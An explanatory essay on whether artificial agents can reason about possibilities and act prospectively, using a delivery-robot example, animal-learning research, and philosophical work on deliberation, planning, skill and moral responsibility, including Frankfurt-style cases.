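# Whether artificial agents can reason about possibilities and act prospectively

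## What it means to reason about possibilities and act on them

Prospection means representing what may happen in the future. An agent acts prospectively when it chooses an action because of what may happen, not only because of what is present, as a driver does when she brakes before a blind bend. Psychologists study this ability in people and animals, philosophers discuss it in accounts of action and responsibility, and computer scientists try to build it into machines. They share the questions of whether a being must have this ability to be held morally responsible for its actions, and whether present AI systems have it. Both questions are hard to answer, partly because "acting on possibilities" covers several different abilities.

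A small example helps to separate them. A delivery robot rolls along a pavement towards a blind corner, and there is a 10% chance that a child is behind it. Keeping its speed gains the robot 1 point for the time saved; hitting a child costs 100. The expected value of going fast, meaning the average result over many such corners, is therefore 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9. Slowing down yields 0 whether or not a child is there. So the robot does better to slow down, although at nine corners out of ten it will have slowed for nobody. Speed begins to pay only when the chance of a child falls below 1%. (Nobody should read the 100 as the worth of a child. The points only fix how large a risk outweighs how large a gain.)

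Suppose three robots with different control systems arrive at this corner. The reactive robot brakes when its camera shows an obstacle. The camera shows an empty pavement, so the robot drives on. Over a hundred such corners, it would on average gain 100 points and lose 1,000.

The cached robot has a cached policy, a set of learned responses that it applies without predicting outcomes when it acts. In training it passed thousands of corners, sometimes fast and sometimes slowly, and after each pass it adjusted a stored score for what it had just done. The scores settled near −9 for going fast at a corner and at 0 for going slowly. Now it looks up the two scores and takes the action with the higher one, without any internal representation of a child.

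The predicting robot stores facts about streets, including what may be behind a wall, how far a robot rolls before it stops, and the penalty for a collision. It has no stored score for corners, so when it reaches one, it calculates the −9 from these facts and slows down.

An observer could not tell the cached robot from the predicting robot. Then the city puts up a barrier that makes a collision at this corner impossible, and an operator sends both robots a message about it. The predicting robot recalculates its score for speed as 1 − 0 × 100 = 1 and speeds up at once. The cached robot's stored score is still −9, so it still slows down. If each pass moves the stored score a tenth of the way towards the latest result, the robot needs 22 fast passes, each worth 1 point, before the score rises above 0. Because its policy is to slow down, it will not make those passes unless somebody retrains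 it.

### Why behaviour in familiar cases proves little

The same contrast has a long history in research on animal learning. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) distinguish caching from tree search. Caching associates an action or situation with a single number for its long-run value, while tree search chains together short-term predictions about what each action in a sequence would lead to. Caching takes little computation, but a cached value does not change when the value of the outcome changes. Tree search adjusts immediately but takes more time and memory.

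The experiments that Daw and colleagues review use this difference as a test. Experimenters train hungry rats to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing by feeding the rats their fill of it or pairing it with illness. They then return the lever but give no food, so that the rats can learn nothing new during the test. Moderately trained rats press much less. After extensive training, rats with one lever and one kind of food keep pressing for food they no longer want. Before the food lost its value, both groups pressed the lever, apparently for the same reason. Brain damage also affects the result. Heavily trained rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to the change in the food's value, while moderately trained rats with damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex become insensitive to it. Daw and colleagues conclude that the brain has both kinds of controller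 and relies on whichever is less uncertain.

A changed situation is therefore a better test than a familiar one, but only if it is new to the system. If the engineers had trained the cached robot at thousands of corners with and without barriers, and sent it the messages each time, it would have a separate score for "corner with barrier" and would speed up as promptly as the predicting robot.

A design between caching and full prediction stores a forecast of where each action leads, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a successor representation. A robot of this kind stores the probability that going fast at a corner ends in a collision, one in ten, and multiplies it by the current penalty for a collision. If a foam bumper cuts the penalty from 100 to 5, the robot calculates the value of going fast as 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and speeds up. If it is told about the barrier, the stored probability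 does not change. The rats faced a change in what the food was worth, which is like the bumper, so their behaviour alone cannot rule out this design.

An agent may make its predictions well before it acts. A robot might rehearse overnight with an internal model of its streets, update its stored scores, and act in the morning from the scores alone. Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior*, point out that behaviour alone often does not reveal whether an agent planned on the spot or drew on earlier simulation. The foresight may also be the programmer's rather than the robot's, as when a programmer who has thought about children writes the rule "slow down at every corner". Rovatsos, in *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, separates the predictions designers make while building a system from those the system makes while running. The Go-playing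 program AlphaGo involved both. Its designers assumed that 30 million positions from human experts' games would represent expert play well enough to train on, and during a game the program estimated the quality of the positions each move would probably lead to.

### Four capacities

In its weakest sense, acting on possibilities means responding to learned signs of later outcomes. A corner is such a sign for the cached robot. Butz and colleagues use "payoff anticipation" for cases where a system predicts how much reward each action will bring without representing what will happen. They also recognise implicit anticipation, in which evolution or a designer has shaped a purely reactive system so well that it seems to look ahead.

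A system may instead represent one expected outcome. This is a form of prospection, but it does not help at the blind corner. The most likely outcome is that nobody is there, so a robot that represents only what it expects will drive on and do as badly as the reactive robot. Butz and colleagues describe a version that needs little computation, in which an agent simulates what normally happens and steps in only if that looks bad. At the corner, the normal outcome looks fine, so the agent would not step in. *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3* (Leahy, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) attributes something similar to three-year-olds, who on this account settle on one location for a hidden prize without marking it as a place where the prize might or might not be.

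To handle the corner, the robot must be able to represent several incompatible outcomes and what each action would bring. The predicting robot has four combinations to consider. Going fast yields −99 if there is a child (1 for the time saved, less 100) and 1 if there is none, while slowing down yields 0 in either case. Weighting the results for going fast by their probabilities gives 0.1 × (−99) + 0.9 × 1, which is the −9 from before. The robot has to treat both states of the side street as possible but mutually exclusive. It also has to distinguish these states, which are not up to it, from its alternative possibilities, the different actions open to an agent at the moment of choice, which here are the speeds it can choose.

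The ability to reason about possibilities and act on them may come in degrees. Redshaw and Ganea (2022), in *Thinking about possibilities*, cite recordings from rats at a fork in a maze. Rhythmic activity in the rats' hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, represented both the left and the right path. Redshaw and Ganea suggest calling such representations implicit, because an animal could have them without being aware of the two possibilities or understanding how they relate to each other.

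Lastly, a being may imagine itself in the future. A woman who pictures herself rounding the corner, hearing the cry and having to face the parents is doing more than the robot's arithmetic. Psychologists call this mental time travel, which means imagining oneself, as if from within, in one's own past or future. *Toward a Taxonomy of Future Thinking* (Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter, 2016) divides prospection into simulation, prediction, intention (setting a goal) and planning, and holds that each can concern either specific events in one's own life or general states of the world. Only thought about one's own life requires imagining oneself. However, the review *What are the essential cognitive requirements for prospection (thinking about the future)?* reports that many theorists regard memory of personal experience as essential to prospection of any kind.

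Claims about acting on possibilities often refer to different capacities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "prospection" as an umbrella term for many types of future-oriented thought. Redshaw and Ganea note an apparent contradiction in their field. Some studies suggest that infants and rodents represent mutually exclusive possibilities, while others find that preschool children and great apes struggle to reason about how such possibilities relate. Some of this conflict may disappear once it is clear which capacity each study measured. Arguments about machines have the same problem. If one person says that a robot acts on possibilities because it slows at corners, and another denies it because the robot cannot imagine itself on the street tomorrow, their claims are compatible because they concern different capacities.

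### Interventions, counterfactuals and modal judgements

To compare actions, an agent needs to know what they would cause, and it can't always learn this from records of what usually occurs together. Suppose that delivery robots slow down near schools. Their logs will show more children around slow robots than around fast ones, even though slowing down does not attract children. To reason about an intervention, the agent supposes that one factor is set to a chosen value and works out what would follow, without first fixing the facts of a particular past case. For example, it might estimate that if a robot goes fast at a certain kind of corner, it will hit somebody one time in ten.

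A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the robot slowed down on Tuesday and a child did step out. If it had gone fast, it would almost certainly have hit her. The probability of a collision is no longer 10%, because the calculation now has to include the fact that the child was there. The textbook section *The Ladder of Causation*, which adapts a table by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, gives everyday examples. "If I study more, will my test score improve?" is a question about an intervention, while "If I had quit smoking a year ago, would I be healthier today?" is a question about a counterfactual.

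Usage of the word "counterfactual" also varies. Many philosophers apply it to any "if it were, it would be" sentence, even one whose if-clause may turn out true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who reasons that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would show exactly the symptoms he shows now. Redshaw and Ganea report that some psychologists include every thought of a single alternative to reality, while others include only thoughts about how the present would be if a past event had gone differently.

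Counterfactuals are also hard to evaluate because they depend on unstated background facts. "Had I struck this match, it would have lit" assumes oxygen and a dry match. Adding a detail can reverse the verdict. If the robot had gone fast on Tuesday, it would have hit the child, but if it had gone fast with the barrier up, it would not have. Still, thinking about what did not happen seems useful for future action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by the psychologist Ruth Byrne in which people who used certain counterfactual thoughts about an event to form plans did better in similar situations later. People who dwelt on how things could have been worse did not improve.

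A modal judgement is a judgement that something is possible, impossible or necessary. The predicting robot relies on one when it judges that the barrier makes a collision impossible. *Reasoning about possibilities*, an article on the psychology of inference, lists three senses of "possible". There may be a child behind the wall, as far as anyone knows (epistemic possibility). The robot may use the pavement, because the rules permit it (deontic possibility). It cannot be both moving and standing still, because the concepts exclude each other (alethic impossibility). A system could reason well about one kind of possibility and poorly about another.

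### World models, language models and moral agents

The predicting robot's store of facts about streets is a world model, an internal representation from which a system can predict the results of its actions. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and try out actions on them. In AI researchers' notation, a world model estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and an action a. A policy is π(a | h, g), the probability of choosing action a given the agent's task g and the history h of its observations and actions. A policy specifies how to act but need not include any prediction of what will result.

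Researchers disagree on how much more the term should cover. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) keeps its definition close to p(s′ | s, a). Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, accepts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu adds that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. Under this broad definition, the cached robot might qualify, and the term would no longer distinguish it from the predicting robot. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, is stricter, requiring a useful model to predict how the environment changes under intervention, not just which observations tend to occur together. The team warns that a program can generate very realistic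 video of the future and still be an unreliable guide to action.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and current AI assistants and agents are built on such networks. Training begins with predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across enormous amounts of writing, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Although next-token prediction was not designed to teach a network how the world works, Zhu explains that it can teach both what people do in a situation and what happens when they do it, because text describes both. This makes language models hard to classify. If asked what a robot should do at a blind corner, a model will very likely answer that it should slow down, but that answer may come from predicting outcomes or from the many sentences in which careful drivers slow down at corners. A narrower question is whether language models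 do latent planning, which means internally representing a later part of their output in a way that shapes the output before it.

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does. Being a moral agent is different from being owed moral concern. A newborn baby is owed a great deal of concern but isn't responsible for anything, and the same is true of most animals, if they are owed concern at all. Conceivably, a machine could also understand and act on moral reasons even though nothing could go well or badly for it. So evidence that a system can suffer would not show that it is a moral agent, nor would evidence that it plans ahead show that it is owed moral concern. The predicting robot acts prospectively, yet few people would blame it for a collision, because it slows down for children only as a result of an engineer setting the penalty for hitting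 one at 100. It would speed up just as readily if the engineer had set the penalty at 5.

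## How philosophers explain the role of the future in action

The predicting robot at the blind corner compares two speeds and chooses the better one. Philosophers call it deliberation when a person thinks about what to do in order to decide, and many have built their accounts of action around it. Others reply that people seldom deliberate, and that skilled action usually goes well without any thought of the future.

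### Deliberation about what is up to us

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people deliberate about things that they can bring about themselves, or with the help of friends, and whose outcome is unclear beforehand. This excludes things that are always the same, such as the diagonal of a square or the solstices, and things that no one's efforts can bring about, such as droughts or the finding of treasure. It also excludes most human affairs, since no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. This sense of "possible" is narrower than the ones in the previous section. Given the robot's information, a child may be behind the wall, but only the robot's speed is a matter for deliberation.

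The deliberator then reasons backwards. A doctor takes it for granted that he will try to heal and considers what would produce health, then what would produce that, until he reaches something he can do now. Aristotle compares this to a geometer analysing a figure, because the last step in the analysis is the first step in the construction. If the doctor finds several means, he looks for the easiest and best. If a step is impossible, for example because it requires money he cannot get, he gives up the search. Aristotle defines choice as the result of this process, a deliberate desire for something in one's own power. On his account, children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, and neither do adults who act on the spur of the moment.

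Aristotle's claim that we deliberate only about means looks false, since people do wonder whether to become doctors. David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that the Greek phrase translated as "means" covers whatever contributes to an end, including what would count as achieving it. On that reading, someone who wants a good life can deliberate about whether medicine belongs in it.

In his treatise on the soul, Aristotle links deliberation to time. He holds that action can bring about only what can be otherwise than it is. Reason and appetite can conflict only in beings with a sense of time, because reason leads them to hold back on account of the future while appetite responds to what is at hand. An immediate pleasure seems good without qualification because we do not see far enough ahead. Aristotle attributes some imagination to all animals, but deliberative imagination only to those that can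 calculate, which combine several images and measure them by a single standard. This resembles the ability needed at the blind corner, to compare what different actions would bring.

### What a deliberator must believe about her options

Aristotle adds that anyone who has the power to do something also has the power to refrain from it. Determinism seems to threaten this power. If every event follows from earlier events and the laws of nature, then when a woman is deciding between a cab and a bus, only one option is possible given the past, though she does not know which. Philosophers disagree about whether she must believe something false to deliberate.

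Peter van Inwagen argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that a person can deliberate about whether to do something only if she believes she can do it. He imagined someone in a room with two doors who believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but has no idea which is which. She can consider which handle to try first, but she cannot deliberate about which door to leave by, because she does not believe of either door that she could leave by it. Van Inwagen also argued that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise. If he is right on both points, a fully determined deliberator always has a false belief about her options, and one who accepts determinism and sees what follows from it holds contradictory beliefs whenever she deliberates.

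In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (1986), Tomis Kapitan replied that deliberators do presume their options are open, but only relative to their own beliefs. They must take each option to be consistent with what they already believe, and presume that they would carry out whichever they chose. Both presumptions can be true even if the past has already settled their choice.

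Derk Pereboom, who doubts that anyone has the free will needed to deserve blame, developed a similar account in 2008. His openness condition is that the woman is uncertain whether she will take the cab and sees no conflict between taking it and anything she treats as settled. His efficacy condition is that she believes that if she judged the cab best, she would normally take it on the basis of her deliberation, and likewise for the bus. The efficacy condition explains the example of the two doors. The person in the room is uncertain which door she will leave by, so her options are open in Pereboom's sense, but she does not believe that judging the left door best would get her through it.

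Dana Nelkin argues that a rational deliberator must believe that her deliberation will explain which action she performs. She can believe this without believing that more than one action is possible, given the past. Determinism does not make her belief about her deliberation false, because the deliberation can be one of the causes of her action.

Suppose a source the woman trusts completely tells her that she will take the cab. She is now certain of it, so on Pereboom's condition she can no longer rationally deliberate about whether to take it, although the causes of her action have not changed. On Nelkin's view she perhaps still can, if the forecast is that she will take the cab because of how her deliberation turns out. It is hard to say which answer is right, since it seems odd to deliberate about something one regards as settled.

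None of these positions implies that a being whose actions are determined cannot deliberate, though on van Inwagen's view it would do so under an illusion. The positions concern only what the deliberator believes. Whether responsibility requires options that really are open is a separate dispute, in which Harry Frankfurt's cases of people who could not have done otherwise play a large part.

### Plans made in advance

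People may have little time to deliberate when they need to act, so they make many of their decisions early. Bratman (1987) built a theory of intention on this fact, treating intentions as elements of partial plans. Many philosophers had explained intention through desire and belief. On their view, a man who raises his arm intending to hail a cab wants a cab, believes that raising his arm will get him one, and raises it because of that desire and belief. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman begins instead with intentions for later. He says people need them because they cannot deliberate without limit at the time of action, and because they have to coordinate what they do with other people and with their own later actions.

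In his example, a man staying at a hotel forms the intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He can then stop wondering when to leave, and his wife can arrange to meet him. But now he has to work out how to get to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, a cab or the bus. He already plans to see an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the limousine, so he doesn't need to consider its price or comfort. He weighs the cab's speed and convenience against its cost, compares it with the bus, and decides on a cab at six. At six he will normally go and find one without reconsidering.

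Bratman points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that people settle on plans even when their options seem equally good. Suppose a man finds a cab and a bus equally good. His desires and beliefs do not favour the cab, yet once he has decided on it, he arranges the rest of his evening around it. This is a reason to think that an intention is more than a combination of desire and belief.

A plan is useful only if the planner does not keep reconsidering it. Donald Davidson compared an intention for the future to an interim report, a judgement based on what one knows so far. Bratman thinks this comparison obscures the pressure to keep intentions stable. Suppose a man plans to take a cab on Sunday. He has to reconsider if he learns that there will be no cabs, because he cannot rationally intend what he believes he cannot do, but he has no reason to if he learns that cabs are cheaper than he thought.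 Now suppose his hotel has just started an evening shuttle that would save him $8, but he would put the trouble of checking the timetable and rearranging his evening at $10. He would switch if he reconsidered, but reconsidering is not worth the trouble, so it can be reasonable to take the cab. He also cannot calculate each time whether to reconsider, since that takes effort too. He relies instead on habits, which Bratman assesses by how well they serve the person's rational desires in the long run.

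Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a high-level design for an artificial agent. One component generates ways to complete the agent's unfinished plans, and another generates new options when the surroundings change. A filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, but an override lets some of them, such as responses to a serious threat, through for deliberation. If the override reacts to everything, plans no longer limit what the agent deliberates about, and if it reacts to too little, the agent misses important changes. The design also leaves plans incomplete on purpose. For example, someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch cannot also plan to pay cash for a book afterwards, but she can plan to buy the book and decide later to use a card.

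Work on reinforcement learning suggests an objection to Bratman's account, in which a person first settles on an end and then looks for means. A program that predicts outcomes can instead compare whole courses of action and choose the end and means together. If the traveller can choose among three days, three kinds of transport and four departure times, there are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 complete trips to compare. Choosing the day first, then the transport and then the time means considering only 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 options, though it may miss the best combination. Settling the end first therefore seems sensible for an agent with limited time, but it is not the only way to act with a view to the future.

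Other critics, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, doubt that reason requires plans to be consistent with one another. Kolodny suggests that such consistency may be only "psychic tidiness". In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) concedes that the general usefulness of planning does not fully explain why a person should keep her plans consistent in a particular case. He adds that norms of consistency and stability track conditions for governing oneself, both at a moment and over time.

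Bratman's traveller need not picture himself in the cab. Michaelian, Klein and Szpunar note in *The Past, the Present, and the Future of Future-Oriented Mental Time Travel* that most research in their field has concerned imagined episodes, although much of people's thinking about the future draws on general knowledge. They describe Klein and Steindam's distinction between lived time, in which a person seems to experience an event in advance, and known time, in which she infers impersonally that it will happen. Known time is enough for the traveller to catch his plane. The predicting robot falls short of Bratman's account because it calculates afresh at each corner and never commits itself to anything that would constrain its later calculations.

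### Rehearsal, intuition and feeling

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), John Dewey describes deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal" in imagination. It begins when a habit conflicts with a new impulse and the person stops acting. She then imagines each course of action and where it would lead, and finds herself drawn to it or repelled. Because she has only imagined the act, she can still take it back. She has made a choice when something she imagines prompts her to act again.

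Suppose the traveller thinks of cancelling on his friend to catch an earlier flight. He imagines the telephone call, hears the disappointment in his friend's voice, and drops the idea. On Dewey's account, the traveller relies on his present response to the imagined call. Dewey rejected the utilitarian picture of deliberation as adding up future pleasures and pains, because future feelings are too uncertain to add. The robot's engineer fixed the penalty for a collision before the robot reached any corner, but a person deliberating as Dewey describes may discover how much an outcome matters to him while imagining it. He may also realise that he wants something different from what he set out to get.

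The feelings people have when they imagine an outcome can mislead them. In a 2007 review, *Prospection: Experiencing the Future*, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson attribute many mistaken predictions about feelings to people leaving out details, when they imagine an event, that will affect them when it happens. This makes rehearsal a less reliable guide than Dewey hoped, though it does not refute his description of how people deliberate.

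Martin Seligman, Peter Railton, Roy Baumeister and Chandra Sripada extended the idea well beyond conscious deliberation. In *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past* (2013), they object that psychologists have too often explained behaviour by drives, habits and past experiences. They argue that people and many animals guide their behaviour by representing possible futures and evaluating how good or bad these would be, and that intuition and feeling are part of this process. On their theory, a nurse who feels uneasy about a patient before she can say why may be responding to a rapid, unconscious estimate of what is about to happen, and her unease prompts her to check on him.

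The theory fits the moderately trained rats in the previous section, which pressed much less once the food had lost its appeal. But the heavily trained rats kept pressing, which looks much more like behavior driven by the past. The nurse's unease might similarly be a cached value that she learned to attach to a certain look from earlier patients, without representing what will happen to this one. In familiar cases, her feeling would be just as useful as one that did represent the future. To support the claim about intuition, researchers would need to show that such feelings change when the likely outcome changes but the familiar signs stay the same. Bulley, in *The History and Future of Human Prospection*, finds this research very promising, but says its subfields still lack a theory that connects simple prediction, as in perception or reinforcement learning, with full mental time travel.

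### Skill without a represented future

Hubert Dreyfus thought that philosophers and AI researchers had modeled all action on how beginners act. A learner driver follows rules and thinks ahead, whereas an expert sees what the situation requires and responds. Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus described skilled movement as a way of easing a felt tension. For example, a visitor in a gallery steps back from a large painting until she sees it well, without first representing the distance she wants.

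Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart reported an experiment in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They had the international chess master Julio Kaplan add numbers that he heard at about one per second while he played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own. The brothers inferred that he was not working out future moves, since the addition occupied his capacity for analysis.

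An informal test of one player is weak evidence. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later used a chess program to check grandmasters' games and found more and larger errors in rapid games than in slow ones, which suggests that time to look ahead helps even the best players. Dreyfus himself allowed that experts deliberate when they have time and the stakes are high. Fluent movement also seems to involve prediction. In 1997 Randall Flanagan and Alan Wing reported that people who move an object in their hand tighten their grip in step with the changing load, without waiting for the object to slip. They concluded that the brain predicts the load. If so, a movement can feel entirely unplanned and still depend on a prediction, though only of the next fraction of a second.

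In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built robots that supported the case against representation. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, so a robot should keep sensing it instead of storing a description. One robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. It drove up to table-like surfaces that its laser scanner detected. When its wheels stopped, its arm began to search, and when a can broke an infrared beam between its fingers, the hand closed. No part of Herbert contained a plan to fetch a can. Each step changed what the sensors registered, which triggered the next step.

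Herbert shows that orderly, apparently purposeful behaviour does not require a representation of its outcome, but some kinds of action may still require one. In a 1991 reply to Brooks, David Kirsh argued that the approach would fail for activities such as taking precautions against future dangers or predicting what other agents will do. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio later called such problems "representation-hungry", meaning that they require a system to deal with what is absent, non-existent or counterfactual. The cached robot slows down for the child behind the wall without representing her, even though she seems to pose such a problem, because corners are a reliable sign of danger. Clark and Toribio's point therefore holds best where no familiar sign stands in for the absent thing. Herbert's behaviour is also orderly only because its designers made it so. Bratman and colleagues classed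 Brooks's work among techniques that compile knowledge in advance so that a machine need not manipulate explicit symbols as it acts.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "agent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers explain agency without appealing to mental states that cause action, and that beings incapable of intentional action seem capable of agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of an agent, natural or artificial, is the ability to build "counterfactual models" of the outcomes of its actions. Strictly, predicting what an available action would bring about is reasoning about an intervention, not a counterfactual. Herbert is clearly not an agent by the paper's criterion, though it might be one in the broader sense the encyclopedia describes.

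### Unity of purpose

A system can predict outcomes accurately and still act in ways that undermine its own goals. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that accounts of AI agency usually overlook this. Some philosophers, such as Daniel Dennett with his "intentional stance", attribute goals to a system wherever its behaviour fits a suitable pattern. This approach ensures coherence, because wildly inconsistent behaviour would not fit the pattern. Others look for real internal representations of goals and outcomes. A system could have these and calculate well with them, yet pursue its goals in ways that cancel each other out.

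In a summary from April 2026, Shea gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep his friends' good opinion. He needs to weigh these goals in a fairly stable way. If he holds back for his friends' sake at one moment and gorges himself the next, he may end up with neither the meal nor their respect. The predicting robot could go wrong in the same way if its penalty for a collision drifted between 100 and 5. At one corner it would value speed at −9 and slow down, and at the next, with the same 10% risk, it would value speed at 0.5 and speed up. Each calculation would be correct for the penalty at that moment, but the robot would give up time to avoid a risk and then accept the same risk to gain the same amount of time.

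Shea treats mechanisms for consistency and unity of purpose as one dimension of agency, alongside how sophisticated a system is at representing goals and working out how to reach them. More complex systems have a greater need for these mechanisms because they have more ways to work against themselves. He does not require perfect coherence, since people are often incoherent too, and he deliberately leaves the term "coherence" loose. Engineers might achieve it through a system's architecture or training. Bratman's filter, which discards options that conflict with existing plans, would be one such mechanism. But coherence does not require foresight, since the cached robot's fixed scores make it treat every corner alike.

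## Whether moral agency requires thought about what might happen

The predicting robot represents a collision before it happens, yet few people would hold it responsible for one. Representing what may happen is therefore not enough to make something a moral agent. It may still be necessary, and there is a short argument for thinking so:

1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons.
2. Many moral reasons concern harms that have not happened.
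3. Acting for such a reason requires representing the harm as possible.
4. Therefore, a moral agent can represent as possible a harm that has not happened.

### Testing the premises

The first premise follows from the definition of a moral agent, although definitions differ. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, uses almost the same definition, but notes that other philosophers have used "moral agency" to mean having moral obligations or acting competently in moral matters.

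Still, the conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. Even if many moral reasons concern future harms, a being could be a moral agent by acting only for the others. Suppose a man pays his debts and thanks people who have helped him, but gives no weight to future events, so he would leave a loaded gun in a playground. He does act for some moral reasons, so the argument needs a stronger opening premise, that a moral agent can act for the main kinds of moral reason, including reasons to avoid causing harm. This is plausible for the responsibility that adults expect of each other, because much of what people owe strangers is to avoid injuring them. But somebody could reply that the man is still a moral agent, though a limited one, just as a colour-blind person can still see. If so, the argument shows only that moral agency without prospection would be very narrow.

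Many moral reasons concern harms that have not happened. In an example of Semler's, Aleks can take a quick path home, on which he would injure a bystander, or a longer path on which nobody gets hurt. The injury counts against the quick path even though it has not happened when he chooses, and never will if he takes the longer one. The bystander's presence on the quick path is a present fact, but it counts against that path only because of what would happen to her if he took it.

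The claim that acting for such a reason requires representing the harm is the weakest part of the argument. The cached robot slows down for a hidden child without representing her. Its behaviour fits a moral reason, but that is different from acting for the reason. Kant's shopkeeper does what honesty requires when he charges everyone a fair price, but he does it because cheating would be bad for business. The cached robot is even further from acting for the child's sake, because its score for speed would also be −9 if the danger behind the wall were a puddle that ruined its motor one time in ten.

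A human driver acting from habit is a harder case. Suppose a woman has slowed down outside the same school every morning for years and no longer thinks about children when she does it. She still seems to be acting for their sake. If she read that the school had moved, she would stop slowing down there, and if she saw a football roll into some other street, she would brake. So the premise is too strong if it requires an agent to think of the harm every time it acts. It is more defensible if it requires that the agent be able to represent the harm, and that this ability can take over from habit when circumstances change.

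Aleks needs little of this ability because he knows where each path would lead and only has to represent one expected outcome for each. But suppose the quick path carried a 10% risk of injuring someone. As at the blind corner, an agent who represented only the most likely outcome would take the risk, so responding to reasons of this kind requires the ability to represent several incompatible outcomes. The argument does not show that Aleks must picture himself on the path, so the view that moral agents must be able to imagine their own future needs separate evidence.

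### Having alternatives and representing them

A person can represent an alternative she does not have, or fail to recognise one she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Fred, who feels sure that he can resist a cigarette and then decides to smoke, though he could not have resisted. His sister Fanny feels too weak to resist and also smokes, though she could have held out with a little effort. Philosophers who write about responsibility have mostly asked whether people must have alternatives to be responsible, rather than whether they must represent any.

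John Locke gives an early case in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Book II, Chapter XXI. A sleeping man is carried into a room with someone he longs to talk to, and the door is locked. He wakes, is delighted with the company and stays willingly. Locke holds that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty, because he could not leave if he wanted to. If he is also responsible for staying, then he is responsible for something he could not have avoided. The usual reply is that staying in the room and deciding to stay are separate acts. The man could not have avoided staying, but he could have decided to leave and tried the door, and people would hold him responsible only for the decision. Locke also describes him as preferring to stay rather than go, which suggests that he has some idea of leaving, even though leaving is impossible.

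Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have avoided it. In one case, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have moved him if he had not already decided, but he acts only on his original reasons. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. In a later case, Jones could not even have decided differently.

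A defender of the principle could answer that Jones was still able to defy the threat. Frankfurt therefore adds a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action and is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would force him, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have decided or acted differently, but this played no part in what he did, so Frankfurt sees no reason to excuse him. Frankfurt instead proposes a weaker principle, on which a person is not responsible for an action if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

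Frankfurt's critics have tried to find an alternative that Jones still has. Some say that Jones keeps the general ability to decide otherwise, as a driver without a car still knows how to drive, and that responsibility requires only this ability. Others say that he could at least have avoided acting on his own, since Black might have had to force him. John Martin Fischer replies that this alternative is too slight to matter, because Jones would then be Black's puppet and would not be doing anything.

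Another objection concerns how Black knows when to step in. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. If this sign guarantees what Jones will decide, a prior cause determines his decision, and philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise.

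Derk Pereboom tried to escape this dilemma with an example about tax evasion. Joe is considering whether to claim an illegal deduction. He can decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurs to him, which could happen at any moment. A device in his brain would make him cheat if it detected such a thought. No such thought occurs, the device stays idle, and he cheats. Joe seems responsible, although he could not have decided otherwise, because the thought he needed would have set off the device.

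Suppose we change Pereboom's story so that the device would have suppressed Joe's moral thought as soon as it began to form. Joe could not then have considered the moral reason on this occasion, although he would still generally be able to think of such reasons. If Frankfurt's reasoning is sound, Joe remains responsible, because the device did nothing. Responsibility would then depend on whether a person can generally think of moral reasons, not on whether they could have thought of this one at the time.

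Not everyone accepts Frankfurt's reasoning. Kadri Vihvelin, who believes that responsibility is compatible with determinism, argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that people who find his stories persuasive have fallen for a bad argument. Fischer grants in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that Frankfurt separated responsibility from control, but denies that this made responsibility compatible with determinism. David Widerker argues that blame, at least, requires alternatives, because anyone facing blame may ask what they should have done instead. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man who coughs during a lecture because an insect has flown into his mouth can ask this, and his critics will have no good answer.

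The argument for prospection holds whichever side is right. Black takes away Jones's alternative but does not interfere with his thinking, and Jones seems responsible partly because he makes up his mind in the normal way.

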